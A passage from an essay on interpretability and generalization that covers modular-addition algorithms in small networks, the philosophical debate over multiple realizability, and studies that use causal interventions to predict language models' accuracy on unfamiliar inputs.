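Memorizing and generalizing can be compared within a single training run of the same network. For about 1,400 passes through the data, the main model memorized the training pairs without using the frequencies it later relied on. When researchers deleted those frequencies from its output at this stage, the model still fit the training pairs. From then until about pass 9,400, the general mechanism gradually formed, but accuracy on new pairs stayed low. That accuracy rose only in the last phase, when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed what remained of the memorized solution. Researchers call this delayed generalization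 grokking.

During training, the solution became more concentrated in its frequencies as it became more general. But this change happened within the same four heads and one MLP block, so a researcher who located the mechanism by component would have found the same parts before and after the model learned to generalize.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found a similar development in a simpler network with $p = 23$. While the network was memorizing, each neuron had a mixture of frequencies. Weight decay later pruned the mixture until each neuron specialized in one frequency and the neurons together covered all 11 frequencies.

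A single neuron in this network produces a noisy score that favours some wrong answers. He, Wang and colleagues compare the way these scores combine to a majority vote. They prove that the errors mostly cancel if the neurons cover every frequency evenly and have evenly spread phases (starting positions on the circle). The proof uses a simplified activation function, but the trained network still worked perfectly when they substituted that function. For two different numbers $x$ and $y$, false peaks remain at $2x$ and $2y$. When adding 3 and 9, the right answer, 12, scores 10.5 in arbitrary units, while 6 and 18 score 4.75 and all other answers score −1. With the same number of neurons, networks with fewer frequencies or unevenly spread phases had a smaller gap between the scores of the right answer and the wrong ones.

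Their experiment also shows a weakness in one test of generalization. At the end of the memorizing phase, the network was right on every pair it had seen and on the mirror image of each, such as 9 + 3 for 3 + 9, but it failed on all other new pairs. The network adds the two inputs' vectors before doing anything else, so their order cannot affect its answer. Sun treated sensitivity to the order of the numbers as a sign that a model lacks a general procedure for addition, but this network lacked one even though it was insensitive to order.

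### Two algorithms with perfect scores

Not every network adds by rotation. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called the method that Nanda and colleagues had found the Clock and discovered another, the Pizza. Both place numbers on circles. The Clock adds the two angles, which requires multiplication. The Pizza takes the point halfway between the two numbers and works out which slice of the disc it lies in. With $w_k = 2\pi k/p$, the scores for one circle are

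$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre of the circle. If $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre and gives almost no information about the answer.

Zhong and colleagues used $p = 59$ and compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention was fixed to be the same for every input. The ordinary model behaved like a Clock and the fixed-attention model like a Pizza. When the researchers kept one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention model's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. Varying the amount of attention between these two settings produced a fairly sharp transition between the two algorithms.

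The Pizza model needs several circles because each one fails on particular pairs. It got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. Its three main circles had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. The table gives the extra factor for two sums that have the same answer, 50.

| Frequency | 30 + 20 | 38 + 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| 44 | 0.13 | 0.34 |

If the circles have equal weight, the first circle provides most of the support for the answer to 30 + 20 and almost none for 38 + 12, so ablating it should do far more damage on 30 + 20. This contradicts premise 1, that a general procedure uses the same parts on every input, if the parts are circles. There is no contradiction if the parts are heads and MLP blocks, because a one-layer model has so few of them that the ones it uses can hardly vary between inputs.

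The three circles have different blind spots, but each applies the same rule to every pair. They differ only in how far apart they place neighbouring numbers. A defender of premise 1 might call them a patchwork rather than a general procedure, but that description better fits the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in language models, because rules such as "the result is between 150 and 180" apply only to some problems.

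Both algorithms generalize perfectly in this study, partly because Zhong and colleagues trained on 80% of the pairs and discarded any run that did not reach 100% accuracy on the rest. Most runs did reach it, but the published comparison cannot show whether one algorithm succeeds more often than the other. There is also no harder test to separate them, because the 3,481 pairs are the entire task, whereas ordinary addition can be tested on longer numbers.

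The two algorithms are also not the only possible ones. Only 34% of the successful one-layer models had clearly circular arrangements of numbers, compared with 6 to 12% of models with two to four layers. The researchers left the other arrangements largely unexplained.

### One algorithm or several

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one method. It starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, which makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a group of numbers, and only one number belongs to both groups.

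A neuron with a single frequency does something similar but less exact. It is active when the answer lies in a certain part of its circle, which narrows the answer to an approximate group. Neurons with other frequencies pick out other groups, and the right answer is where the groups overlap. McCracken and colleagues report that this description fits Clocks, Pizzas, and simpler networks without attention.

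They also prove how many frequencies such a method needs. If a network uses $m$ frequencies drawn at random, the right answer leads every other by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln p - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

When $\rho = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, four frequencies are enough for $p = 113$, and eight are enough for a $p$ one hundred times larger. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew logarithmically with $p$, except in networks with one hidden layer and no learned placement of the numbers, which used every frequency.

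McCracken and colleagues found single-frequency networks only rarely, at the edge of the range of training settings they searched. These networks are extremely concentrated solutions to modular addition, but poor ones because their margins are small.

### Equal test scores, unequal generalization

All the successful networks in these experiments learn to answer correctly on nearly every possible input. Language tasks are open-ended, so good test scores can conceal large differences between networks. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small final classifier and the order of the training examples. On new examples of the same kind, they all scored between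 83.6% and 84.8%.

The researchers then tested the copies on sentence pairs designed to defeat a shortcut, the assumption that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. For instance, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this one, the copies scored between 0 and 66%, with an average of 19%, while guessing would score 50%. Across all the examples designed to defeat this shortcut, they scored between 5 and 55%. Every copy scored at least 93% on the matching examples where the shortcut gives the right answer, so the better copies were not simply more reluctant to say that one sentence implies another.

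McCoy and colleagues conjecture that training can end in many different solutions that fit the data equally well. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites supporting work by Juneja and colleagues (2022), who later found that the copies that did relatively well on the harder test and those that failed it lay in separate basins, or regions of weights with low loss.

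McCoy and colleagues did not look for circuits in these models, so their results don't show whether the better copies used more consistent circuits. Location and performance can vary independently. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compared training runs of Pythia-14M, a very small language model, on working out the meanings of ambiguous words. Performance developed similarly in every run, but the layer containing the most important attention heads varied markedly.

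In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of models that score alike but generalize differently. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. In the training data, a string was either properly nested, like "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A model could therefore learn either to check the nesting or to compare the numbers. The string "))((" distinguishes the two rules, because the numbers match but the nesting is wrong.

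All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the familiar kinds. On strings like "))((", most models followed one of the two rules. A smaller group judged these strings by their first bracket alone, even though that rule would have failed on many familiar strings. Li and colleagues suspect that these models learned the first-bracket rule early in training and still have a circuit for it, which they suppress on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones.

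In some models, certain attention heads distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones up to that point. Models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule, but ablation showed that some types of these heads made the model less likely to follow it. The effect of ablating a head on familiar strings was also only weakly correlated with its effect on unfamiliar ones. A circuit could therefore be perfectly consistent across familiar inputs and still leave out the components that determine how the model generalizes.

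## Multiple realizability and whether one function needs one mechanism

The Clock and the Pizza are two ways of computing the same sums. Philosophers have debated a broader claim since the 1960s, called multiple realizability, that different physical kinds can realize the same function or mental kind. If a single network can realize one function in different ways, premise 1 fails, because a model could have a general procedure and still use different parts on different inputs. But the debate has also produced the best philosophical reason to care about consistency, that evidence about one mechanism may be weak evidence about another.

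### One function, many physical kinds

Hilary Putnam introduced the multiple realizability thesis in 1967 as an objection to the theory that every mental state is identical to a brain state. If pain is a brain state, humans, reptiles and octopuses must all be in the same physical-chemical state whenever they are in pain. Putnam thought this very unlikely, given how much their brains differ. He proposed instead that pain is a functional state, meaning one defined by its causes and effects, a view known as functionalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes pain as a state that results from bodily damage and leads to crying out, nursing the injury and looking for relief. An octopus can be in such a state without a brain like a human's.

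Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument from psychology to the other sciences above physics. He argued against the thesis that all true theories in these sciences should eventually reduce to physical theories. One of his examples was Gresham's law. As Loewer (2009) explains in *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?*, if two kinds of money have the same face value but one is intrinsically worth more, people hoard the more valuable kind and it drops out of circulation. Money can be gold, paper or an electronic record, so no single physical kind corresponds to it.

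A defender of reduction could define pain by listing its physical states, as "the human state or the reptile state or the octopus state". Putnam dismissed this idea without argument. Fodor answered that laws connect natural kinds and that a list of dissimilar states is not a natural kind. Kim (1992) pointed out in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* that this answer is close to circular, because Fodor also defined kinds as the things that laws connect.

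Comparing species is like comparing separately trained networks, whereas premise 1 is about one network with fixed weights. Terence Horgan (1993), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, offers a closer match when he suggests that a mental state might have radically different realizers in one person's brain at a single moment. Kim also allows that a designer might build alternative mechanisms for one state into the same system. Ordinary computer programs already vary in this way. McClamrock (1993) points out in *Emergence Unscathed* that a variable in a running program can move from one memory location to another and remain the same variable. Someone who recorded only which memory cells mattered would get different results at different moments, even though the program had not changed.

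### Kim's argument from jade

Kim accepts that mental states have many realizers, but argues that this makes them unfit for scientific laws. The argument has three premises:

1. A law must be about a kind whose observed cases support expectations about unobserved ones. Kim's word for this property is projectibility.
2. A mixture of kinds that work differently is not projectible.
3. A function with several different realizers is such a mixture.

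Kim's example for the second premise is jade, a name that covers two minerals with different molecular structures, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose geologists examine millions of pieces of jade, find them all green, and then discover that every piece was jadeite. They have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite, so they should not regard "jade is green" as well confirmed, even though every piece they examined fits it.

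If mixtures were projectible, confirmation would be far too easy. *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (Block, 1996) gives a medical example. Suppose ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis and failed none. All 50,000 also have "arthritis or lupus". If their cases confirmed that ibuprofen helps everyone with arthritis or lupus, they would also confirm that it helps people with lupus, although the records contain no information about lupus.

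A category is a mixture in this sense only if its members work differently; being able to divide it in two is not enough. Every emerald is either African or non-African, but finding that African emeralds are green is still good evidence that emeralds from elsewhere are green, because the two groups are alike in the ways that matter.

Kim supports the third premise by arguing that a psychological regularity holds because of its underlying physical mechanism. Suppose researchers find that sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious. This happens because of how human brains are wired. If Martians feel pain through very different brains, the results from humans are no reason to expect the same of Martians. Kim concludes that there can be no unified science of pain, only separate theories of human pain, reptile pain and Martian pain.

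A second argument in the same paper is about causal powers. Kim holds that sciences group things by what they can cause, and that each instance of pain can cause exactly what its physical realizer can cause, so pains with different realizers belong to different scientific kinds. McClamrock replies that things can belong to one kind without sharing all their causal powers. Astronomers, for instance, can group orbiting bodies by mass, position and motion while ignoring their chemistry. This is a good reply to the argument from causal powers, but it doesn't answer the jade argument, which is about what we can infer about one realizer from observations of another.

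### Replies from Fodor and Block

The third premise cannot be true of every function or property with several realizers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that temperature is a different microscopic property in a gas, a solid and a plasma. Yet heat flows from hotter bodies to colder ones whatever they are made of. The open question is what distinguishes cases like temperature from cases like jade.

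In *Special sciences*, a sequel to his 1974 paper, Fodor (1997) answers Kim by distinguishing a function from the list of its realizers. According to Loewer, Fodor argues that evidence supports a generalization only under a particular description. "Pain" and the list of physical states that could realize it may apply to exactly the same cases, yet observations could support generalizations about pain without supporting generalizations about the list. Kim had considered a similar reply in 1992 and objected that it locates the problem without solving it.

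Fodor also distinguished closed lists of realizers from open ones. Only jadeite and nephrite could be jade, but things unlike any known animal, perhaps made of silicon, could conceivably feel pain. Block, who reports the distinction, thinks it supports Kim, because an open-ended variety of mechanisms is even less likely to be projectible.

Fodor's reply also gives little help to a researcher who has looked inside a model. Someone who knows only that a model adds correctly can reasonably expect it to keep doing so. But a researcher who finds that it adds in two different ways has a specific reason to doubt that results for one apply to the other, even if both are called "addition". Fodor admitted that he had no explanation for why different mechanisms should produce the same regularity.

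Block's explanation has two parts. First, natural selection, learning and deliberate design push different mechanisms towards the same results. Pens vary greatly in material and construction, but they don't dissolve in ink, because people design them to hold it. By itself, this pressure produces only superficial similarity, since selection and design favour whatever works. Second, the laws of nature limit how anything can be built. Block calls this the Disney principle, because teacups think and talk only in Disney films. An eye, for example, needs a material that transmits light without destroying much of the information in it, so eyes that evolved separately share more than their function.

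Some properties should therefore carry over from one realizer to another. Roger Shepard found that the probability of treating a new stimulus like a familiar one falls roughly exponentially with the psychological distance between them. The same curve fits pigeons' perception of colour and people's perception of Morse code. Shepard also showed that, given a few simple assumptions about a creature's needs and surroundings, a good engineer would build this curve into it. So Block expects to find the curve in the next evolved creature tested.

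Other properties are quirks of one realizer. In the Second World War, some pilots of unpressurized planes felt pain connected with old dental work done without a local anaesthetic. The air in their sinuses expanded as they climbed, and stimulating the lining of the nose can bring such pains back. Natural selection is very unlikely to have favoured this effect, and we have little reason to expect it in a creature whose pain works differently.

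Block concludes that projectibility comes in degrees and depends on the property. This account seems better than Fodor's or Kim's, but it can be difficult to apply because nobody knows which properties selection favoured. For example, it may be useful for pain to be distracting, since this makes an animal attend to an injury, but Block points out that someone running from a bear with a sprained ankle would do better to ignore the ankle.

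### Two mechanisms in one model

Kim's argument applies directly to a model that handles some inputs by one mechanism and others by another, because success with the first mechanism is then weak evidence about the second. Suppose that a model gets 100 out of 100 sums right when the longer number comes first, and a researcher wants to predict how it will do when the longer number comes second. If every success rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely before the test, the chance that the same mechanism gets the next sum right is 101/102, or 99%. A separate mechanism that the researcher knows nothing about has a chance of only 50%. A researcher who is 70% sure that the model uses one mechanism for both orders should therefore put the chance of a right answer at

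$$0.7 \times 0.99 + 0.3 \times 0.50 \approx 0.84$$

Evidence of a consistent circuit would raise the 70%, which would raise the prediction. Sun's results for Gemma-2-2b fit this reasoning, since swapping the two numbers changed the circuit and sometimes the accuracy.

One reply is that a model's mechanisms are more closely related than two minerals, because the same training process shaped them all. When any mechanism produces a wrong answer in training, the weights change to make that answer less likely. Training therefore selects for correct output, which on Block's account should carry over from one mechanism to another. If training leaves every mechanism right about 95% of the time, the 0.50 in the calculation becomes 0.95 and the prediction rises to 98%, so consistency makes hardly any difference.

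However, training selects for correct output only on the kinds of input it includes, and only weakly on rare ones. If all the sums in the example were longer than any in training, the researcher would have no reason to assume 95% for the second mechanism, and the prediction would go back to 84%. The pilots' pain is a close parallel, because human nerves did not evolve in conditions that included high-altitude flight. A model's answers to twenty-digit sums may likewise be a by-product of how one mechanism happens to work, even if training has made its answers to two-digit sums reliable.

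The jade argument is therefore strongest for unfamiliar inputs, which are also the ones that test for a general procedure. It gives researchers a reason not to extend results from one mechanism to another, but it does not guarantee that results about a single mechanism extend to new inputs, which researchers also want from consistency. The calculation assumed that a mechanism is equally reliable on every input it handles, which is not true of a lookup table.

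If a model has separate mechanisms, researchers should test each one on its own, much as Kim would have separate theories of human and Martian pain. Otherwise a test with thousands of sums might include hardly any that use the second mechanism, just as the geologists' millions of samples included no nephrite.

### When two mechanisms count as different

To apply the argument, one must decide which differences matter. Lawrence Shapiro (2000), as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that steel and aluminium corkscrews are not different realizations of a corkscrew, because the two metals are alike in every way that matters for removing corks. The circuits that Makou and colleagues found for copying common and rare words may be a similar case. The circuits contained different connections, but most worked almost as well on each other's words. For predicting success, they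 were more like African and non-African emeralds, which are the same mineral, than like jadeite and nephrite, which are different minerals that are both called jade.

Shapiro then poses a dilemma. Two devices that are alike in the properties that matter are not different realizations, and if they differ in those properties, any laws they share will be "numbingly dull", such as the law that mousetraps catch mice. The second half is less of a problem for research on generalization, because a researcher would want to know that a Clock and a Pizza both give the right remainder for every pair of numbers, even if that law is dull.

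Many apparent cases of multiple realization may come from describing functions loosely and mechanisms in detail. Bechtel and Mundale (1997) make this objection in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, using hunger as their example, and develop it further in a 1999 article. Humans and octopuses share a state of hunger only if "hunger" means something broad, such as a state that makes an animal look for food. At that level of detail, neuroscientists can often treat different brains as alike too. A more detailed description would separate the brains, but also the two kinds of hunger, because humans and octopuses look for different foods in different ways.

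Studies of neural networks can create the same mismatch by describing a function loosely and its mechanism in detail. "Subtraction" loosely describes what Llama 3 8B does with both 226 − 68 and 85 − 47, but the lists of active neurons differ because the neurons respond to different ranges, digits and remainders. If we describe the neurons' functions in equal detail, those differ too, so the two sets of neurons are not two realizers of one function.

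Matching the level of detail cannot settle every case, because functions and mechanisms can usually be redescribed so that they correspond one to one. Bechtel and Mundale say that the appropriate level depends on the purpose of the comparison. If the purpose is to predict which new inputs a model will get right, the difference between two mechanisms matters when they would fail on different inputs, whether or not they involve the same heads and MLP blocks.

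### One place, several mechanisms

Bechtel and Mundale also argue that neuroscientists could not map brains as successfully as they do if multiple realization were common. In the early twentieth century, Korbinian Brodmann mapped 47 areas of the human brain. His wider work drew on 55 species and gave corresponding areas the same numbers. Researchers who study brain damage assume that losing a given area would impair the same ability in anyone. Brain imaging researchers average results over many people and still find common patterns. Much of the research on human vision relies on experiments with monkeys. Bechtel and Mundale take the success of these methods as evidence that the same areas serve the same functions in different individuals and related species.

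In the blog post *Brain lesions and multiple realization*, Aizawa grants that functions may have a fixed place in the brain but replies that "univocal localization does not entail univocal realization". The primary visual cortex (V1) might perform the same function in everyone, but its neurons might be organized in many different ways to do so. Similarly, a tailpipe is always at the far end of a car's exhaust system, but there are many kinds of tailpipe.

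Some readers defended Bechtel and Mundale in the comments. One argued that neuroscientists identify V1 by how its cells are organized as well as by its location. Finding the same area in two brains might therefore mean finding the same organization. Another argued that Bechtel and Mundale were describing a working assumption, which a few exceptions would not undermine. Aizawa answered that if researchers define an area as the part that performs a certain function, it is circular to cite the area as evidence that the function has one realizer.

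Brain scans are too coarse to settle whether one function needs one mechanism. Figdor (2010) notes in *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions* that the two most common types measure blood flow or blood oxygen over millions of neurons at a time. Different arrangements of neurons could therefore produce the same image.

Aizawa's point is even stronger for transformers. Researchers identify an MLP block by its layer, not by how its neurons are organized, so they cannot defend the inference as the reader did for V1. A block that matters on every sum may still process different sums in different ways. Earlier experiments include an example of each combination of place and mechanism.

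| | One mechanism | Different mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| One place | Three name movers in GPT-2 small copy whichever name they attend to | Late MLP blocks in Llama 3 8B apply different heuristics to different sums |
| Different places | Different heads in Pythia-160m act as name movers at different stages of training | Small transformers copy words with attention heads and give memorized answers with MLP blocks |

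Llama's MLP blocks are the most misleading case for someone who infers a general procedure from a consistent location.

### Degeneracy and recovery from damage

Figdor argues that neuroscience supports multiple realization, because neuroscientists already have a biological version of it, called degeneracy. Much of the apparent conflict between the two comes from treating specialization as localization. An area can be specialized for a function even if other areas also perform it and the area has other functions. Strict localization requires one area to be solely responsible for one task. Broca's area, for example, is named after Paul Broca, who located speech production there. Researchers now think that speech production involves more distributed regions, and that Broca's area also helps process musical syntax and perceive rhythmic motion.

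Figdor also distinguishes two ways of deciding whether two brain networks are the same. The first compares only which areas are active together, and the second also compares how the areas influence each other. Researchers can similarly compare transformer circuits by their components or by their connections.

Patients sometimes regain an ability after losing the brain area that supported it, which seems to be good evidence for multiple realization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that recovered patients usually perform worse than they did before the damage, so they may not have regained the same function. Maimon and Hemmo (2022) object that the mechanisms responsible for recovery existed before the damage, so recovery does not show that the brain has found a new way to realize the function.

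However, the fact that a second mechanism existed before the damage doesn't seem enough to rule out multiple realization. If a brain always contained two different mechanisms that could each do the job, it had two realizers before the damage as well as after. The second mechanism counts as a realizer if it can perform the same function. A backup head that can copy names is therefore a second realizer of the name movers' function, but a component that merely opposes the name movers is not.

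### How far a function limits its mechanisms

In *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, Polger and Shapiro (2023) suggest that philosophers find multiple realization obvious partly because they think of the mind as a computer program, which can run on many kinds of machine. They doubt that this comparison supports multiple realization. One can describe a stomach as a function from undigested to digested food, but that is a poor reason to regard it as a computer. They also argue that even if mental states were computational, they would not automatically be multiply realized.

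Their doubt about whether brains compute does not apply to transformers, which are computer programs. The same trained model can run on different types of chip, which is an uncontroversial case of multiple realization. But this has no bearing on generalization, because the chips perform the same calculations apart from small differences in rounding. The important question for generalization is whether different weights, or different parts of one network, can perform the same function.

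Whether a function needs one particular mechanism depends on how much the function requires. Cao (2022), whom Polger and Shapiro list among recent critics of multiple realization, argues that a function constrains what can realize it. Block reaches a similar conclusion from his Disney principle. There may be countless ways to build a simple logic gate, including one made of cats, mice and cheese, but Block guesses that there are only a few ways to build something that thinks.

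Fewer mechanisms can add correctly as the numbers get longer. A lookup table, a patchwork of heuristics and column addition can all add two-digit numbers. For numbers of up to twenty digits, a complete lookup table would need about $10^{40}$ entries, which no network could store. A patchwork of rules that each cover a narrow range would also be too large. Column addition only has to repeat the same steps more times. Other methods remain possible, but any correct one must let the lowest digits affect the highest, as they do in 999,999 + 1.

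The wider the range of inputs a model handles correctly, the fewer mechanisms could explain its success, and the more those mechanisms must have in common. Many different mechanisms could explain success on a narrow range. For instance, the copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues trained scored nearly the same on familiar kinds of sentences but very differently on sentences where the shortcut fails.

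## Predicting behaviour on new inputs from causal roles

A circuit's causal role is the variable it represents and the effect that changing this variable has on the output. Two circuits can run in the same MLP blocks and still have different causal roles. For example, column addition computes a carry, while a patchwork of heuristics doesn't. A researcher therefore can't tell from a circuit's location alone whether the model computes a carry and uses it as column addition does.

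### Swapping a carry between two sums

To test for a causal role, researchers use a form of activation patching called an interchange intervention. For the carry, it has four steps:

1. Name a variable that the procedure computes. The carry from the ones column is 1 for 47 + 38 and 0 for 41 + 32.
2. Find a place in the model that seems to represent this variable, such as a few directions in the residual stream after a certain layer.
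3. Run the model on 41 + 32, save the activation at that place, and insert it while the model runs on 47 + 38.
4. Make the same swap in column addition by hand and compare the answers. With a carry of 0, the ones column of 47 + 38 still gives 5, but the tens column gives 4 + 3 + 0 = 7, so the answer is 75.

If the model also answers 75, that supports the hypothesis. If it still answers 85, either the place doesn't control the carry or another part of the model has compensated for the swap. If it answers 73, the swap has transferred the whole answer from 41 + 32. An ordinary ablation would show only that the place matters.

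One pair of sums is not enough, because a patchwork could also produce 75. The swap might replace the range for 47 + 38 (80 to 88) with the range for 41 + 32 (70 to 78) and leave the last digit as 5. Taking the activation from 12 + 21 instead would distinguish the two mechanisms. The carry is again 0, so column addition still gives 75, but the patchwork's range becomes 30 to 38, so it gives 35.

Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy. In a simplified version of the notation in *PLOT* (2026), this is the share of pairs for which

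$$N(b;\, R \leftarrow R(s)) = P(b;\, Z \leftarrow Z(s))$$

where $b$ is the input that receives the swap, $s$ is the input that supplies the value, $N$ is the network, $R$ is the place in it, $P$ is the procedure and $Z$ is its variable. If the two sides agree for every possible intervention on the procedure's variables, the procedure is a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler description that responds to interventions as the network does. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes this theory as a common language for mechanistic interpretability.

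Nobody can test every intervention on a large model. *PLOT* cautions that a high score supports the match only on the pairs tested. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) defines a weaker relation, interchange abstraction, for cases where researchers can check only states the model itself produces.

The place need not be a whole component. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for directions in a layer's activations that make the swaps succeed. If the rows of a matrix $Q$ are those directions, at right angles and of length 1, the activation after the swap is

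$$r' = r_b + Q^{\top}Q\,(r_s - r_b)$$

For instance, suppose that each activation has two entries, with $r_b = (2, 1)$ and $r_s = (1, -2)$, and that the variable lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8), where the activations have values of 2 and −1. The swap changes $r_b$ to (0.2, −1.4), which has a value of −1 along that direction and the same perpendicular component as before. In their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues found that DAS was the best method for locating variables, while features from sparse autoencoders were no better than single entries of the activation vector.

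### Predicting which answers are right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether causal roles can predict which of a model's answers will be right. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct five tasks for which earlier studies had proposed at least part of a procedure. For each task, they then changed the inputs in two ways without changing what the model had to do. The table gives one of the two changes for each task.

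| Task | Variable | Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names: give the name that occurs once | Whether it is the first or second name | Chinese poets' names, in Chinese | 98% → 83% |
| Prices: is a price within a range? | Whether it passes the lower and upper limits | Lira sign replaces dollar sign | 96% → 91% |
| Countries: which country is a city in? | The country | Prompt in another language | 90% → 86% |
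| Multiple choice: exam questions | Position of the chosen option | Extra option claiming "The correct answer is A" | 65% → 55% |
| Refusal: pretend not to know Harry Potter | Whether to refuse | Reworded question | 97% → 92% |

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, uses interchange interventions to test each new answer. Suppose that a new sentence mentions Li Bai and then Du Fu, and the model answers "Li Bai". If it found the answer by the usual procedure, the located activation should represent "first". The researchers insert this activation into sentences that the model is known to complete correctly, such as one where Anna and Tom are at a school and Anna gives a book to someone. The right answer is Tom, but with "first" inserted, the model should answer "Anna". With $x$ as the new input, $v(x)$ as the value its variable should have, and $b_1, \ldots, b_k$ as the known inputs,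 the score is the share of successful swaps:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\left[N(b_i;\, R\leftarrow R(x)) = P(b_i;\, Z\leftarrow v(x))\right]$$

A high score predicts that the model's answer to $x$ is right. The researchers can infer $v(x)$ from the new input or from the model's answer. Inferring it from the answer is more useful, because anyone who can work out the correct position already knows the correct name. With this method, however, if the model computes the wrong position and uses it consistently, the swaps will succeed even though the answer is wrong.

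The second method, value probing, requires less computation. The researchers train a linear classifier to read the variable's value from the located activation, using only inputs the model got right. If the classifier is confident about a new input, they predict that the model will answer correctly. Low confidence may mean the activation lies between two values or outside the range of familiar ones.

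Huang and colleagues compared both methods with ones that ignore causal roles. One uses the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its own answer. Another trains a probe to separate right from wrong answers using activations at the last token of the prompt. They also trained this kind of probe at the variable's location. The next table gives the chance that each method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, first on familiar inputs and then on changed ones. A score of 0.5 means guessing. For confidence, each figure is the best of four versions.

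| Task | Confidence | Probe at last token | Probe at variable | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.914 → 0.806 | 0.804 → 0.611 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
| Prices | 0.804 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.955 → 0.693 | 0.888 → 0.777 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
| Countries | 0.836 → 0.908 | 0.895 → 0.808 | 0.895 → 0.910 | 0.603 → 0.691 | 0.924 → 0.939 |
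| Multiple choice | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.798 → 0.774 | 0.785 → 0.810 |
| Refusal | 0.682 → 0.739 | 0.940 → 0.648 | 0.940 → 0.650 | 0.774 → 0.649 | 0.919 → 0.772 |

On familiar inputs, knowing the causal role often didn't help. The ordinary probes did better than counterfactual simulation on prices and refusal, and confidence did better on multiple choice. On changed inputs, counterfactual simulation was best for all five changes in the table and for eight of the ten overall. Its lead on prices and refusal depended on extracting the answer from the model's text. Comparing only the first tokens of the output lowered its scores to 0.624 and 0.655.

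The table also helps separate the benefit of locating a variable from the benefit of testing its effect. With Chinese names, moving the probe from the last token to the variable's location raised its score from 0.607 to 0.806. Testing the variable's effect at that location raised the score to 0.997. Value probing, which reads the same variable without testing its effect, scored only 0.611.

Another experiment on the countries task varied how unfamiliar the inputs were. Each prompt contained two example cities from one country, followed by a city from another. When the examples came from Vietnam, the model was 89% accurate, and both confidence and counterfactual simulation scored about 0.93. When they came from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the best confidence score fell to 0.739, but counterfactual simulation still scored 0.931.

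### What the predictions depend on

Counterfactual simulation still depends on location. For the names task, Huang and colleagues looked for the variable in layers 9 to 12, at the second occurrence of the repeated name. They chose the best location using familiar inputs, then used it for every new input. Because the location is always the same, it can't by itself distinguish inputs where the model will succeed from those where it will fail. The prediction comes from checking whether the variable is present and working there on each input.

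Some variables predict poorly even when the swaps work. Higher interchange accuracy generally went with better predictions, but this relationship disappeared as accuracy approached 100%. Some early-layer activations had strong causal effects but predicted little. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not it then answers correctly.

Successful prediction also does not prove that a model has learned a general procedure. Counterfactual simulation predicted the model's successes on the countries task too, which Huang and colleagues describe as a lookup table.

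The prices task may be a counterexample to premise 1, that a general procedure uses the same parts on every input. The model seems to answer "no" as soon as a price fails the lower limit, without using the check against the upper limit. This method is correct for any price, but one of its two variables matters only on some inputs.

These changes altered names, symbols, languages and wording, but kept the number of steps the same. Adding longer numbers, by contrast, would require more steps. The study therefore shows that causal roles can predict success under unfamiliar conditions, but it does not show whether they can do so on longer problems.

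### Known circuits on altered inputs

A description of a circuit's causal role can fail on new inputs even when the circuit still works. Nainani and colleagues showed this by testing GPT-2 small's original circuit for indirect object identification on sentences with extra mentions of "Mary". When both names occur twice, the three-step description doesn't predict either name, but the circuit's output favoured the correct one more strongly than the full model's did.

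| Sentence | Full model's margin | Original circuit's margin | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| "Mary" occurs twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" occurs three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

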